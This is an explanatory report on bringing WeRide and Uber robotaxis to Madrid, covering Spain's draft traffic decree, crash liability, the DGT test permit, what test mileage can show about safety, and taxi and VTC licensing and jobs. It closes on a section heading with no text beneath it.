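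The Interior Ministry has drafted a decree, *Real Decreto por el que se modifican el Reglamento General de Circulación* (2024), that would allow fully automated vehicles on Spanish roads and treat the driving system as the driver whenever it is active. The bans on phones, headphones and screens would not apply during that time. The company that holds the system would have to make sure it obeys the traffic rules.

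Under the draft, a robotaxi would need both type approval and a check that it follows Spanish traffic rules before it could go on the road. A technical service chosen by the DGT would do the check, although the DGT could let some companies certify themselves. The vehicle register and the car's papers would then record what the system can do and where it may operate. The DGT would also write a safe-driving manual for automated systems. Among other things, a car would have to respond safely to police officers directing traffic and stop by itself in a safe place when it reached the limits of its domain.

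The decree was still not in force in late November 2026. The DGT's list of rules in preparation, *Normativa en elaboración*, includes it alongside a separate decree on pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The two are easy to confuse because both amend the General Traffic Regulation. The government approved the decree on vulnerable road users on 23 June (DGT, 2026), but that did not legalise driverless cars. Five months later, the Spanish carmakers' association, Anfac, was still calling for faster reform to permit commercial deployment (Fuentes, 2026, *El coche autónomo pide paso en España*).

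Anfac's complaint about the delay is fair, though it has an interest in fast approval. Almost five years after parliament authorised the rules, companies can test a robotaxi in Spain but cannot register one for ordinary driverless use. A company would be unwise to plan a launch that depends on the decree arriving within weeks.

### Who is liable in a crash

If a GXR on test injured a cyclist in Hortaleza, the safety operator would count as the driver for all purposes under ES-AV, even if the system was steering. The company that holds the authorisation has ultimate responsibility for safe operation. Spanish law generally makes drivers liable for the injuries they cause even when they are not at fault, unless the crash was caused solely by the victim or by force majeure. In practice the cyclist would claim from the car's insurer, which can't refuse on the grounds that a computer was driving.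 The €10 million of cover that the DGT requires should be enough for almost any single crash.

The code gives the operator the driver's responsibility, even though someone who has watched a system drive well for weeks may find it hard to react within a second when it makes a mistake. Whether a court would blame the operator personally would depend partly on how well the company had trained them.

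Once the cars leave the test programme, there may be no operator to treat as the driver. The draft decree treats the system as the driver under certain parts of the traffic regulation and requires the system's holder to comply with them. This helps determine who is responsible for running a red light, but it does not settle who pays compensation. The vehicle's insurer would probably still pay the victim first, then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer if their product was defective.

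Such claims should become easier under the EU's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024. It expressly treats software as a product and was written to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already in Madrid before then may fall under the older rules, so different rules could apply to two identical GXRs. In November, as the tests began, *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad* (Hombrados, 2026) reported continuing doubts about insurance and civil liability.

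### One GXR, from import to a driverless paid ride

The table follows a single GXR from China through the full process, including the steps in the draft decree.

| Step | Approval | Who grants it | Available in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customs clearance | Spanish tax agency | Yes |
| 2 | Technical assessment for tests | Independent evaluator, such as INSIA | Yes |
| 3 | ES-AV authorisation with a safety operator, and temporary plates | DGT | Yes |
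| 4 | ES-AV authorisation in Phase 3 with no operator in the car | DGT | Yes |
| 5 | EU type approval of the vehicle and its driving system | Approval authority of any member state; in Spain, the Industry Ministry | Yes, within the 1,500 limit |
| 6 | Certificate that the car follows Spanish traffic rules | Technical service chosen by the DGT | No, draft decree only |
| 7 | Ordinary registration for automated use | DGT | No, draft decree only |
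| 8 | Passenger-transport licence | Regional or municipal authorities | Depends on transport law |

Once the evaluator in step 2 has assessed one GXR, it does not have to examine another if AVOMO declares that the two have the same equipment and configuration. For step 3, AVOMO gives the DGT the car's chassis number and software version, a map of the routes, a safety plan and proof of insurance. It also names the safety operators, who must have held a driving licence for at least two years, and declares that they have the right training. The car then receives its plates and an ES-AV sticker for the windscreen.

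After enough supervised driving, AVOMO asks to remove the operator from the car. If this needs a new authorisation, AVOMO must submit a full report on the earlier tests, and the DGT again has up to three months to decide. The car must also carry a connected warning light for breakdowns, which staff must be able to switch on remotely if nobody is on board.

The passenger-transport licence comes last in the table because the example ends with a driverless paid ride. The companies want to open a supervised commercial service first, and that service would need the licence right after step 3, as soon as it charged a fare.

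The companies could also skip steps 5 to 7 by staying in Phase 3, where a GXR could carry passengers with no operator on board and, if transport law allowed it, for a fare. They could renew the test authorisation every two years. The first driverless rides in Madrid will probably happen this way if the decree takes much longer. But a test authorisation is a weak basis for buying hundreds of cars, because the DGT can shrink or suspend the fleet if the results worry it.

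## From the June agreement to road tests, February to September 2026

Uber named Madrid as a robotaxi market in February 2026, four months before it announced a partner there. It was aiming for driverless cars at the time, but by September it and its partners had permission to test 20 cars with an employee in each.

### Uber's February plan

Uber said that it would deploy autonomous vehicles in Madrid before the end of the year. Thykjaer reported that the company was already discussing the rules and practical arrangements with the Madrid authorities, but had not announced which areas the cars would serve or whether safety drivers would ride in them at first. Thykjaer did not mention WeRide or any other developer.

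Madrid made commercial sense for Uber, whose turnover in Spain had grown by 50% in 2025. The company also listed London and Los Angeles as robotaxi cities. Uber can name a city early without committing to a supplier.

The end-2026 date was therefore set when the project had no permit and no publicly named car. Uber may already have been negotiating with WeRide, but neither company could have known how long the DGT would take or what the first tests would show, so the date looks more like a business goal than an engineering estimate.

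### The June agreement

On 2 June WeRide and Uber announced what they called Spain's first commercial robotaxi pilot. Uber would take the bookings, WeRide would supply the driving system and AVOMO would look after the cars. Trained operators would be on board at first.

AVOMO may do more than maintenance. The companies said the transport service would be "carried out with Avomo", according to Self Driving Cars 360's *WeRide, Uber & Avomo plan robotaxis for Madrid*. This wording suggests that AVOMO, rather than Uber or WeRide, would be the passengers' legal carrier.

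WeRide and Uber plan to open 11 more cities after Madrid by 2030, or about one every five months from June 2026 to the end of 2030. A long delay in Madrid would therefore affect later launches too, since the same engineers and managers presumably have to move on to them.

In June, the three companies were "committed to adding hundreds of robotaxis as key performance milestones are met", Self Driving Cars 360 reported, "including the expansion of fully-driverless commercial service". TNW took this to mean that the companies would add hundreds of cars first and remove the operators afterwards. But driverless service could itself be one of the milestones, in which case most of the cars would arrive only after the operators had left.

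The second order makes more financial sense, because every supervised car needs paid staff while it is on the road. The companies did not publish the milestones, so nobody outside the project can tell how close it is to meeting them. A milestone could be a number of kilometres without a crash, a maximum waiting time for passengers or a target cost per ride.

Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's autonomous business, called Madrid a natural place for a leading European market and pointed to a clear regulatory path. The path to a test permit was clear, because ES-AV had been in place since 2025, but the government had yet to pass the decree that would allow ordinary driverless service. TNW called the regulatory path "the variable" in the plan.

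### Who pays for the cars, and who carries the risk

WeRide's partners are to provide at least some of the money for the fleet. Under its "asset-light" approach, established partners "contribute fleet investment and platform support", according to the version of the June announcement on the travel-industry site TravelMole. The platform is Uber's, but the fleet investment could come from Uber, AVOMO's parent company, an outside investor such as a leasing firm, or a mixture of them.

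In a separate deal in July 2025, Uber agreed with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro to deploy at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. Uber or its fleet partners would own those vehicles. The three companies in the Madrid project have not said who owns the vans there.

Uber will probably collect the fare, keep a commission and pass the rest to the fleet company, much as it does for ordinary hire-car rides, but WeRide also has to be paid. WeRide can earn money by selling the van with its equipment installed, charging for software and remote support for as long as the van runs, or taking a share of each fare. Taking a share of fares is riskier for WeRide than selling the vans outright, because its income then depends on how many people use the service.

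An example with invented but plausible prices shows why the operator matters so much to all three companies. Suppose a van completes 20 rides a day, close to WeRide's average in China, and each ride costs €14.

| One supervised van, one day | Euros |
|---|---|
| Fares: 20 rides at €14 | 280 |
| Uber's commission at 25% | −70 |
| Safety operators: 14 hours at €18 | −252 |
| Left for the van, electricity, cleaning, insurance and WeRide | −42 |

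The van loses money even before its purchase price is counted. Without the operators, it would have €210 a day to cover the remaining costs, including remote staff. Higher fares would help, but Uber's ordinary cars in Madrid limit how high they can go. Whoever employs the operators will therefore want to know who covers the loss.

If the launch slips by three months, the owner of the vans has 20 expensive vehicles earning nothing, and AVOMO may have trained operators with no passengers to carry. AVOMO has the most direct legal exposure because it holds the permit, although all three companies announced that they had received it. AVOMO therefore has to answer to the DGT for software that WeRide wrote. Its contract with WeRide may pass some of that risk back, but the terms are private. The DGT's code also requires the safety operators to work for AVOMO, though not necessarily full-time or exclusively.

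WeRide has less money invested in Madrid, but a serious crash there could damage its business in other countries. The American developer Cruise lost its California permits and stopped its driverless cars nationwide after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business a year later. Uber is better protected because it works with several developers.

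Several basic terms of the June agreement were still not public, including the fares, the division of revenue, any minimum number of vans the partners must buy, and whether Uber could bring a rival developer into Madrid.

### What the DGT authorised on 10 September

The companies announced the DGT's permit on 10 September, 100 days after the June agreement. The application date is not public, but if AVOMO applied around the time of the agreement, the DGT took about the full three months it has to decide.

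The permit lets the companies start preparing the service with "mapping, route validation and operational readiness testing", according to *Spain grants first national Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* (Awan, 2026). The first phase covers 20 vehicles in high-demand areas of Greater Madrid, with a specialist supervising in each. The companies did not define the three kinds of preparation, but the terms have fairly standard meanings in the industry.

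**Mapping** means driving every street in the area, usually several times, while the sensors record it. Engineers turn the recordings into the car's detailed map and mark what sensors cannot easily interpret alone, such as which traffic light applies to which lane or where other traffic may use a bus lane at certain hours. A person can drive the car at this stage.

**Route validation** means letting the system drive the mapped streets and checking what it does. The car may handle a junction safely but choose the wrong lane for the next turn, or stop for a passenger where it blocks a garage entrance. Engineers correct the map or the software and run the route again. After a software change, they also have to repeat earlier routes in case the fix has caused a fault elsewhere.

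**Operational readiness testing** rehearses the work that supports the driving. Staff book trips in a test version of the app, and AVOMO practises charging and cleaning the cars and returning them to the road. They also need to practise handling problems, such as a flat tyre in a tunnel or a passenger who leaves a door open and walks away. AVOMO's experience in Austin and Atlanta should help most here.

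Manuel Puga, the chief executive of Moove Cars Group, similarly said when the permit came through that successful deployments begin "long before the first commercial ride", according to Awan's report. After the permit, AVOMO had at most 112 days left in the year to finish all three kinds of work.

The permit alone did not open the service to the public. In *Confirmado*, a report for the Spanish car site Motorpasión, Otero (2026) wrote that people could not yet order an Uber with nobody at the wheel. According to the headline, however, they would be able to order the cars before the end of the year. In her introduction, Otero called them "20 coches sin conductor" (20 driverless cars), although each has a specialist on board.

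The companies described the tests as a foundation for future commercial services "under the DGT ES-AV framework". They evidently expect to sell rides within the test programme rather than wait for the new traffic decree. It is less clear whether the September authorisation will also cover paid rides or whether AVOMO will need the DGT to change it. The companies listed "regulatory milestones" among the things they still had to achieve, so at least one official step probably remained.

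### Was it an operating permit or a test permit?

Sources gave the permit different names. Alvarez (2026), in *WeRide, Uber, and AVOMO receive Spain's first national permit*, followed the companies' English wording and called it a national "operating permit". The Chinese version on 新浪汽车 uses *yunying paizhao*, which Internet Info Agency's *WeRide, Uber, and AVOMO Secure Spain's First L4 Autonomous Passenger Vehicle Operating License* (2026) translated as "operating license". The Chinese term usually suggests a licence to run a business. Monika still used "operating license" in October but added that it permitted deployment and testing.

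Other journalists were more careful. RTP, the Portuguese public broadcaster, described licences for testing in *Uber recebe autorização para testes de condução autónoma em Madrid* (2026). Popa (2026) also wrote that the permit covered testing in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*.

The DGT's language supports them. The subject line of its 2025 instruction is "authorisation of testing of automated vehicles on roads open to general traffic", and its Spanish guide for applicants uses *autorización de pruebas*, or test authorisation. According to Luis A., the DGT lists AVOMO's authorisation as number FVA-02/2026 in a register of authorised tests. "Operating permit" has some basis, because the DGT's code covers both "testing and operations", but the code applies to vehicles that have not yet entered service, so "test permit" is more accurate.

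If the DGT numbers its permits in order, the authorisation number means it had already issued one other in 2026. The companies claimed only that theirs was Spain's first national permit for Level 4 *passenger* vehicles, so the earlier one may have been for a different kind of vehicle or a lower level of automation.

The English and Chinese announcements also differ on the size of the fleet. The English version lists 20 vehicles, while the Chinese version uses *shushi tai*, meaning "dozens" or "several tens", which most readers would take to be well over 20. Twenty is the right figure for September, since the register lists 20 and Lamor reported about 20 vans on the road ten days after the announcement. The fleet could grow to "dozens" later if AVOMO asks the DGT to add more vehicles of the same kind and the DGT agrees.

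A statement by Jennifer Li, WeRide's finance chief, differs in a similar way between the two languages. In English she said that the partners were "one step closer to bringing autonomous mobility to Spain before the end of 2026". In the Chinese text she said that they would work to open the country's first commercial robotaxi service to the public by the end of 2026, as planned. A supervised test drive could arguably satisfy the English sentence but not the Chinese one. The Chinese announcement also says that the project has cleared the key regulatory hurdle and entered a final sprint before launch.

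These differences matter because WeRide has shares in New York and Hong Kong and investors who read each language. Anyone who read only the Chinese text would reasonably have expected a larger fleet, a business licence and a nearly certain launch. However, both versions included the proviso about unfinished preparations and regulatory requirements, and translation may explain some of the difference in tone.

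### The first weeks on the road

The vans started work within days of the announcement. Lamor reported on 20 September that they were black, carried cameras, radar and other sensors, and had drivers on board. They were covering about 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas, a town just north of Madrid, and Hortaleza, a district in the north-east of the city.

That is a square five kilometres on each side, or about 4% of the area of the city of Madrid, though part of it may lie outside the city boundary. This side of Madrid has several neighbourhoods built since the 1990s, with wide avenues, large roundabouts and blocks of flats with their own garages. It is a sensible place to start, but good results there would be weak evidence of how the vans would perform in the old streets around the Puerta del Sol.

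The choice of area also suggests what the companies mean by "high-demand areas". This part of the city has offices, shopping centres and many commuters, and the airport is close by, but most tourists stay elsewhere. If the commercial service opened in the same 25 square kilometres, many visitors and most residents of Madrid would have no reason to use it.

The vans were collecting data on signs, road layout, the surroundings and the behaviour of other drivers. Road layout and signs go mainly into the map. Other drivers' behaviour matters more for the prediction software, which has to account for habits such as how closely people in Madrid follow the car ahead and how often they leave a roundabout from an inner lane. If the software is built on the assumption that everyone follows the rules, the car will either brake too often or have crashes that a local driver would have anticipated.

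Each van must also carry a recorder to help investigate incidents. The DGT prefers one designed for automated driving, which typically logs when the system was on and when it asked a person to take over. It also accepts an event data recorder, like those in ordinary new cars, which stores data from just before, during and after a collision. The first type is much more useful for working out whether the software or the operator was in control.

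It is unclear how much of the driving the system did in these first weeks. "With a driver" could mean an operator watching the system or a person steering the van to collect map data, and WeRide was only starting to map Madrid in September. In November, Hombrados still wrote that Madrid "will test" autonomous cars. The vans may have spent much of the autumn mapping with people at the wheel, and driven themselves regularly only later.

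The DGT warned that driverless cars would take a long time to reach the market. This could be consistent with the companies' target, but only if their "commercial service" is small and closely supervised. The companies wanted to carry a few paying passengers, with operators on board, under a test authorisation. The DGT may have been thinking of the point at which a company can register driverless cars and run them like any other vehicle, which needs the unfinished decree. The warning can hardly have come from hostility to the project, since the DGT had just issued the permit and had written its rules partly to attract such tests.

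### What the tests can show about safety

If the 20 vans each drive 150 kilometres a day for 90 days, roughly the time available between mid-September and mid-December, they will cover 270,000 kilometres in total. Even if the system does all of the driving and nobody is hurt, these figures would not show that the vans are safe.

If injury crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none in *n* kilometres is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Having no injury crashes in 270,000 kilometres therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ 270,000, or about 11 per million kilometres. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three".

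Spain records about 100,000 injury crashes a year. Assuming its roughly 35 million motor vehicles average 10,000 kilometres a year each, human drivers have about 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres. The limit from the clean test record is nearly 40 times that rate.

The rate for human drivers on these streets could be quite different from the national rate. City driving produces more crashes per kilometre than motorway driving, and many crashes involve two vehicles, so an individual driver is involved in one more often than the national rate suggests. Police also miss some minor injuries. The table therefore shows what would happen at several rates.

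| True rate per million km | Injury crashes expected in 270,000 km | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (rough national estimate for human drivers) | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 11 | 3.0 | 5% |

A fleet ten times as dangerous as the average Spanish driver would still have a 44% chance of finishing the three months of tests without injuring anyone, so an injury-free result would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

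A single injury crash in 270,000 kilometres would also leave the fleet's true crash rate uncertain. The 95% range would run from about 0.1 to 21 injury crashes per million kilometres, so the fleet could be safer than human drivers or many times worse. Investigators would learn much more from the details of the crash than from the rate. The crash would be a serious warning if a van hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, but might not be if another driver hit the van from behind at a red light.

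The fleet would need to drive 10 million kilometres without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its injury-crash rate was below 0.3 per million kilometres. Twenty vans would take about nine years to drive that far. Three hundred vans could do it in just over seven months, but the companies would then have put them all on the road before having the evidence.

The example has two further problems. The operators will prevent some crashes, so a clean record measures the system and the operator together. The vans will also keep driving the same streets. If the test area has 300 kilometres of road, the fleet will cover that distance ten times a day, or 900 times in the 90 days. This is excellent practice for those streets, but the 900th pass along a quiet avenue adds much less information than a first pass along a new street.

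The tests are much better at measuring common events. Suppose operators have to take over for safety reasons 27 times, or once every 10,000 kilometres. The 95% range is roughly once every 7,000 to 15,000 kilometres, which is narrow enough to be useful. If those takeovers fell from 16 in the first month to 8 in the second and 3 in the third, over the same distance each month, the drop from the first month to the third would be very unlikely to come from luck alone. WeRide could reasonably conclude that the vans were improving on those routes, as long as the operators had not become less quick to intervene.

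Engineers can also replay the recording of each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. The van might have braked half a second later and stopped safely, or it might have hit the cyclist. Because one takeover that prevented a death is more worrying than ten that prevented nothing, a count of takeovers alone can make the system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

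Stops in awkward places, hard braking and calls for remote help are even more frequent, so a few weeks of driving should give reliable figures for them. These events matter to passengers and to drivers stuck behind the van, but nobody knows exactly how well the events predict injuries. The DGT acknowledged in its code that some safety measures for automated vehicles are new or still being developed, and it intends to use the test programme to find out which ones work.

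## Taxi drivers, ride-hailing licences and jobs

The DGT's permit allows AVOMO's vans on the road, but selling rides in them requires a taxi or VTC licence. Both licences are designed for vehicles with a driver, so a van with nobody in the front seat qualifies for neither. A van with a safety operator can probably meet the VTC rules.

### How Madrid licenses paid rides

The regional *Reglamento de los Servicios de Transporte Público Urbano en Automóviles de Turismo* (Comunidad de Madrid, 2005) governs how councils grant taxi licences and how holders may use them. Madrid and the nearby towns in its taxi area have roughly 15,700 taxis, a number that has barely changed for decades. Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025) proposed a small increase, with new licences for wheelchair-accessible taxis.

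The region issues VTC authorisations. It had about 9,000 in late 2023, according to miracorredor.tv's *La Comunidad de Madrid prepara la aprobación del primer Reglamento de VTC*.

| | Taxi | VTC |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the licence | City council, under regional rules | Regional government |
| How passengers get a ride | In the street, at a rank, by phone or by app | Advance booking only |
| Price | Official tariff, or a fixed price agreed beforehand | Set by the company, with limits on surge pricing |
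| Vehicles in and around Madrid | About 15,700 | About 9,000 in late 2023 |
| What the driver needs | Municipal taxi permit | Regional VTC permit |

Across Spain, the number of VTC cars has grown relative to taxis. *El transporte urbano entra en una nueva era con menos taxis* (Otero, 2026) reported 2.2 taxis for every VTC car, down from 5.8 in 2018. *Robotaxis are coming to Spain, but who pays the price?* (Freeman, 2026) gave 62,406 taxi licences and 24,764 VTC licences for March 2026, or about 2.5 taxis per VTC car. The two probably used different counts, but both figures are well below the 2018 ratio. In Madrid the ratio is lower still, at about 1.7.

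The Madrid region's power over VTC cars is fairly recent. In 2018 the Spanish government restricted national VTC authorisations to journeys between municipalities but gave their holders four more years to work within cities, as a 2022 bill in the Asamblea de Madrid, the regional parliament, explains. Before that period ended, the parliament passed Law 5/2022, which brought VTC cars into the region's own transport law (BOE, 2022) and allowed them to keep working in the city. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Sentencia 88/2024, de 5 de junio de 2024* (Tribunal Constitucional, 2024), under which a region has power over urban VTC journeys that take place entirely within its territory. The region therefore has a strong legal basis for writing its own rules on paid robotaxi rides in Madrid.

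It has also tightened the rules for drivers. Since 2 October 2026, VTC companies in the region may employ only people who hold a regional permit. To get one, drivers must prove earlier experience or pass a 60-question test on subjects such as navigation, first aid and accessibility, according to a June announcement by the Comunidad de Madrid (2026). The region had issued just over 6,700 permits by April (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026) and nearly 20,000 by the start of October (Herrera Nieto, 2026). The October figure counts drivers, not cars, although the article's headline refers to "20,000 VTC". It suggests that each VTC car has about two drivers, who share it in shifts.

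### Which licence could a robotaxi use?

A robotaxi with a safety operator on board is arguably an ordinary VTC car. ES-AV treats the operator as the driver, so the passenger is hiring a car with a driver, even if the operator rarely touches the wheel. The operators would then presumably need the regional VTC permit as well as AVOMO's training.

In *Madrid se prepara para tener robotaxis este otoño*, Vallejo (2026) reported that AVOMO's parent company, Moove Cars, was contributing VTC licences to the project and that Uber owned 30% of Moove Cars. Uber would therefore share indirectly in the fleet company's profits and losses, as well as taking a commission on rides.

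Two licensing details could still cause trouble. A VTC authorisation belongs to a particular vehicle, and the region checks that vehicle's environmental class in the DGT's register. The GXR is electric, so it should pass easily, but the region may have to make an allowance for the test vans' temporary plates. The current test area also crosses a municipal boundary. A ride within Hortaleza is urban, but one from Alcobendas to Hortaleza probably counts as interurban, so the vans would need authorisations that cover both.

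Wheelchair access is another possible obstacle. According to a November 2025 memorandum by the Comunidad de Madrid, since January 2025 every new car acquired by a company with ten or more VTC authorisations has had to be wheelchair-accessible until one in ten of the cars it offers is. If Moove Cars has not reached that share, the rule could apply to the GXRs.

Without an operator, the legal problem is much harder. There are several ways the companies or the authorities might try to solve it:

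- **A taxi licence.** A taxi also needs a driver with a permit, so the region and the council would have to change their rules. Most licences belong to people already in the taxi trade, who would have to agree to sell or share them.
- **Self-drive rental.** Car-sharing companies in Madrid rent out cars by the minute without a VTC licence. But a robotaxi passenger does not drive the car, so a court would probably regard the ride as passenger transport.
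- **Free rides.** The companies could carry people as part of a test without charging them. This might avoid the licensing problem, but it would not be a commercial service.
- **A new authorisation.** The region could create a permit specifically for automated passenger transport.

Vallejo, citing the newspaper El Confidencial, reported in July that the region would issue no new VTC licences for robotaxis. Companies would instead reuse up to 100 existing ones and obtain an "additional authorisation for autonomous transport" for each. The aim was to avoid another conflict with the taxi trade.

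This is a sensible compromise for a trial, because every robotaxi would replace an ordinary VTC car and the number of cars for hire would stay the same. It would also work for driverless vans, but only if the new authorisation lifts the requirement for a driver. A permit that only adds safety conditions to a VTC licence would leave that requirement in place.

The companies plan to run hundreds of vans, more than the limit of 100 licences, which the region was to divide between operators. Other companies also want licences. Vallejo named Waymo and Cabify, a Spanish ride-hailing company, among Uber's rivals for the Madrid market. An equal split among four operators would give each 25 licences, enough for WeRide's first 20 vans and only five more.

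Companies could challenge a permanent limit in court. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Barcelona limit of one VTC licence for every 30 taxi licences. The court held that authorities may restrict numbers to manage traffic or protect the environment, but not to protect the income of taxi businesses. A temporary limit during a safety trial would be easier to defend than one meant mainly to avoid conflict with taxi drivers.

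### What the region has decided

The Comunidad de Madrid is preparing its first mobility law, which also covers public transport and low-emission zones. By September 2025, a public consultation had produced more than 100 proposals from transport, logistics and technology companies and associations (Comunidad de Madrid, 2025). Experts and regulators were to form a working group on autonomous vehicles within weeks. Rodrigo, the regional transport minister, said the government was paying special attention to proposals from strategic sectors such as the taxi trade.

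Comunidad de Madrid's *Decreto 59/2026, de 1 de julio, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2026) changed the region's VTC regulation in July 2026, a month after the WeRide announcement. The decree is separate from the robotaxi rule. The region's own accounts of the reform describe new badges for VTC cars, easier rules for accessible vehicles and limits on surge pricing, and do not mention self-driving cars.

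The pricing limits would still apply to a robotaxi with a VTC licence. The Comunidad de Madrid (2026) explained in May that companies may raise prices only when the authorities have declared exceptional circumstances, such as severe weather or a very large event, and by no more than 75%. A €14 ride could then cost at most €24.50. Ordinary busy periods do not count, so Uber could not cover the operators' wages by charging more on Friday nights.

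The licensing question was probably still unsettled in December. El Confidencial reported in July that the rules and licences were already in place and that the companies had to act next. Vallejo was less convinced and wrote in his headline that almost nobody was clear about how the service would work. *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi no admite atajos* (2026), a guest column published in El Español on 2 December, described the region's decision to promote a pilot project as part of a historic change in urban mobility. It argued that automation in the taxi sector allowed no shortcuts and that the authorities should "regulate now".

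The July account and the December column may describe different stages. A regional government can decide how many licences to allow long before it publishes the conditions for using them. An operator needs those conditions in writing, including who may apply, how much insurance the region requires and what happens to the VTC licence when the trial ends.

The region's pilot may also be broader than WeRide's project. According to Vallejo, the first trials could take place in central Madrid, in Alcobendas, and in Leganés and Móstoles, two large towns south-west of the city. The Comunidad de Madrid (2026) announced in April that Leganés is also due to get Spain's first on-demand autonomous bus. The Comunidad de Madrid's September headline about autonomous cars and taxis may also mean that the region wants taxi owners to take part.

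### The dispute over robotaxis

Many taxi owners are self-employed and bought their licence from a previous holder, often for more than €100,000. If robotaxis take enough rides, an owner could lose income and the value of the licence, possibly while still repaying the loan for it. An employed VTC driver has no licence to lose but could be out of work sooner, because the employer decides which cars to replace.

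Freeman also argued that more money could leave the local area if large technology companies took over the fleets, because taxi owners spend much of their income nearby, on repairs, insurance, housing and restaurants. This is plausible for Madrid, where the software comes from Guangzhou and the booking platform from California, although the depots, electricity and fleet staff would still be local.

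Reusing VTC licences addresses part of the taxi trade's complaint, since it adds no cars. But each driverless van could spend more time on the road. Two drivers working 40 hours a week each can keep a car in service for 80 hours, while a driverless van could run for 140 hours a week if it spent four hours a day charging and being cleaned. One hundred vans could therefore provide as many hours of service as 175 two-driver VTC cars. Taxi drivers would have reason to ask for a limit on hours or rides as well as on vehicles.

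In *Madrid y el momento del coche autónomo*, Enrique Dans (2026), a professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid, argued for going ahead. He accepted that jobs would be affected in the medium term but said that delaying innovation "protects nobody". In his view, other cities would gain the experience first, and Madrid would end up buying systems designed elsewhere.

The argument for starting early is stronger for the city than for its drivers. A five-year delay would protect a 60-year-old taxi driver well, since he or she could retire before the change arrived. It would do less for a 30-year-old, who might be better off starting to retrain now. Madrid is already buying a system designed elsewhere, so by starting early the city would mainly learn how to regulate and run such a service.

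Dans also asked what the city should get in return for allowing robotaxis. Their sensors record roadworks, the state of the streets and dangerous spots, and he suggested this information could help the city manage traffic. The council could use it to find junctions where the vans often brake hard, for example, before anyone is injured there. The city would need clear privacy rules first, because the same cameras also film pedestrians.

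The regional government's main argument is safety. In April Rodrigo said autonomous vehicles would reduce crashes and improve traffic flow. WeRide has published too little crash data to support the safety claim for its own cars. Robotaxis could improve or worsen traffic, since they may brake more smoothly than human drivers but add to traffic when they drive empty to the next passenger.

Uber has discussed the rules with the Madrid authorities since at least February, as Euronews (2026) reported. Regulators normally consult a company that wants to open a service, and the region consulted other transport businesses too. But the talks with Uber give taxi drivers a fair reason to demand that the region publish the full conditions before the first paid ride.

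Moove Cars can profit from robotaxis through AVOMO even if they take rides from its ordinary cars, but a small VTC company with no agreement with a developer would face the same competition without a share of the proceeds. TNW reported that Moove Cars' chief executive, Manuel Puga, presented Madrid as the next phase after nearly two years of work with Uber in the United States.

The city council has no vote on the DGT's permit or on VTC licences, but it manages the streets where the vans would stop. Mobility councillor Borja Carabante's objection to Tesla's drive through the centre suggests that the council will insist on a say in where robotaxis operate.

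### The effect on jobs

The first phase is too small to have a noticeable effect on driving jobs. Its 20 vans amount to about 0.08% of Madrid's roughly 24,700 taxis and VTC cars. If each van completed 20 trips a day, together they would provide about 400 rides a day.

A supervised van also saves no driver's wage, because AVOMO has to pay an operator to be in it for the entire shift. If the 20 vans each ran 14 hours a day, their operators would work 1,960 hours a week. With an average working week of 35 hours after holidays and sick leave, AVOMO would need 56 operators. The 20 VTC cars that the vans replaced would have had about 40 drivers, so the first phase could slightly increase the number of people in driving seats. VTC drivers would be obvious candidates for these jobs, since they know the city and many already have the regional permit.

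Jobs start to disappear when the vans run without operators on board. Suppose that 300 driverless vans replace 300 ordinary VTC cars. AVOMO's American business has just over 200 staff for about 400 vehicles, which gives a rough idea of how many depot jobs would remain. For remote assistance, the example uses WeRide's figure of 40 cars per person and assumes that covering each post day and night takes five people.

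| 300 driverless vans in place of 300 VTC cars | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Drivers no longer needed, at two per car | −600 |
| Charging, cleaning, repairs and fleet management | +150 |
| Remote assistance, with eight posts staffed around the clock | +40 |
| Net change | −410 |

The actual job loss could be larger. Ordinary VTC fleets already employ cleaners and mechanics, so some of the 150 depot jobs would not be new. If WeRide's remote staff worked outside Spain, Madrid would not gain the 40 jobs. If the vans ran longer hours, they could also take rides from more than 300 cars.

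Other factors could reduce the net job loss. If each remote assistant could handle only ten vans in an unfamiliar city, the service would need about 150 assistants instead of 40, and the net loss would fall to about 300 jobs. If the DGT required one remote operator to be ready to take control of each van at all times, the companies would save no labour. The vans might also attract new passengers and so replace fewer existing rides.

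A loss of 600 driving jobs would be about 3% of the nearly 20,000 people with VTC permits. If the loss were spread over several years, normal turnover could absorb most of it without dismissals. With the reported limit of 100 licences, the loss would be about 200 driving jobs, or 1%. But if driverless vans eventually replaced all 9,000 VTC cars, the same ratios would give a net loss of more than 12,000 jobs, which turnover could not absorb quickly. The long-term effect on employment depends much more on how far the region lets the fleet grow than on whether 20 vans start in December or March.

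People with few qualifications or who have recently moved to Spain can become VTC drivers after a short test. Among the new jobs, cleaning and charging vans would be similarly accessible, but repairing lidar sensors or managing a fleet requires training. Freeman reported that robotaxi companies in the United States have also paid food-delivery workers to close doors that passengers left open, in one case €9.74 a time. This work gives couriers useful extra income but does not replace a full-time driving job.

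There are still few good studies of how driverless services affect drivers' pay, so the closest well-studied precedent is the arrival of Uber. In a 2018 paper, Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared American cities before and after Uber opened there. They found that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to cities where Uber had not yet arrived, but they found no fall in the number of taxi drivers. Uber added thousands of cars and drivers to those cities, whereas Madrid's robotaxis would at first replace existing VTC cars, so their early effect on taxi earnings should be much smaller.

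Robotaxis may not undercut human drivers on price at first. In San Francisco, the price-comparison company Obi found in spring 2025 that a Waymo ride cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many passengers paid more for a car without a driver. If passengers in Madrid did the same, the first drivers to lose work could be those who serve higher-paying customers, such as business travellers and airport passengers.

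## The launch date and the competition, October to December 2026

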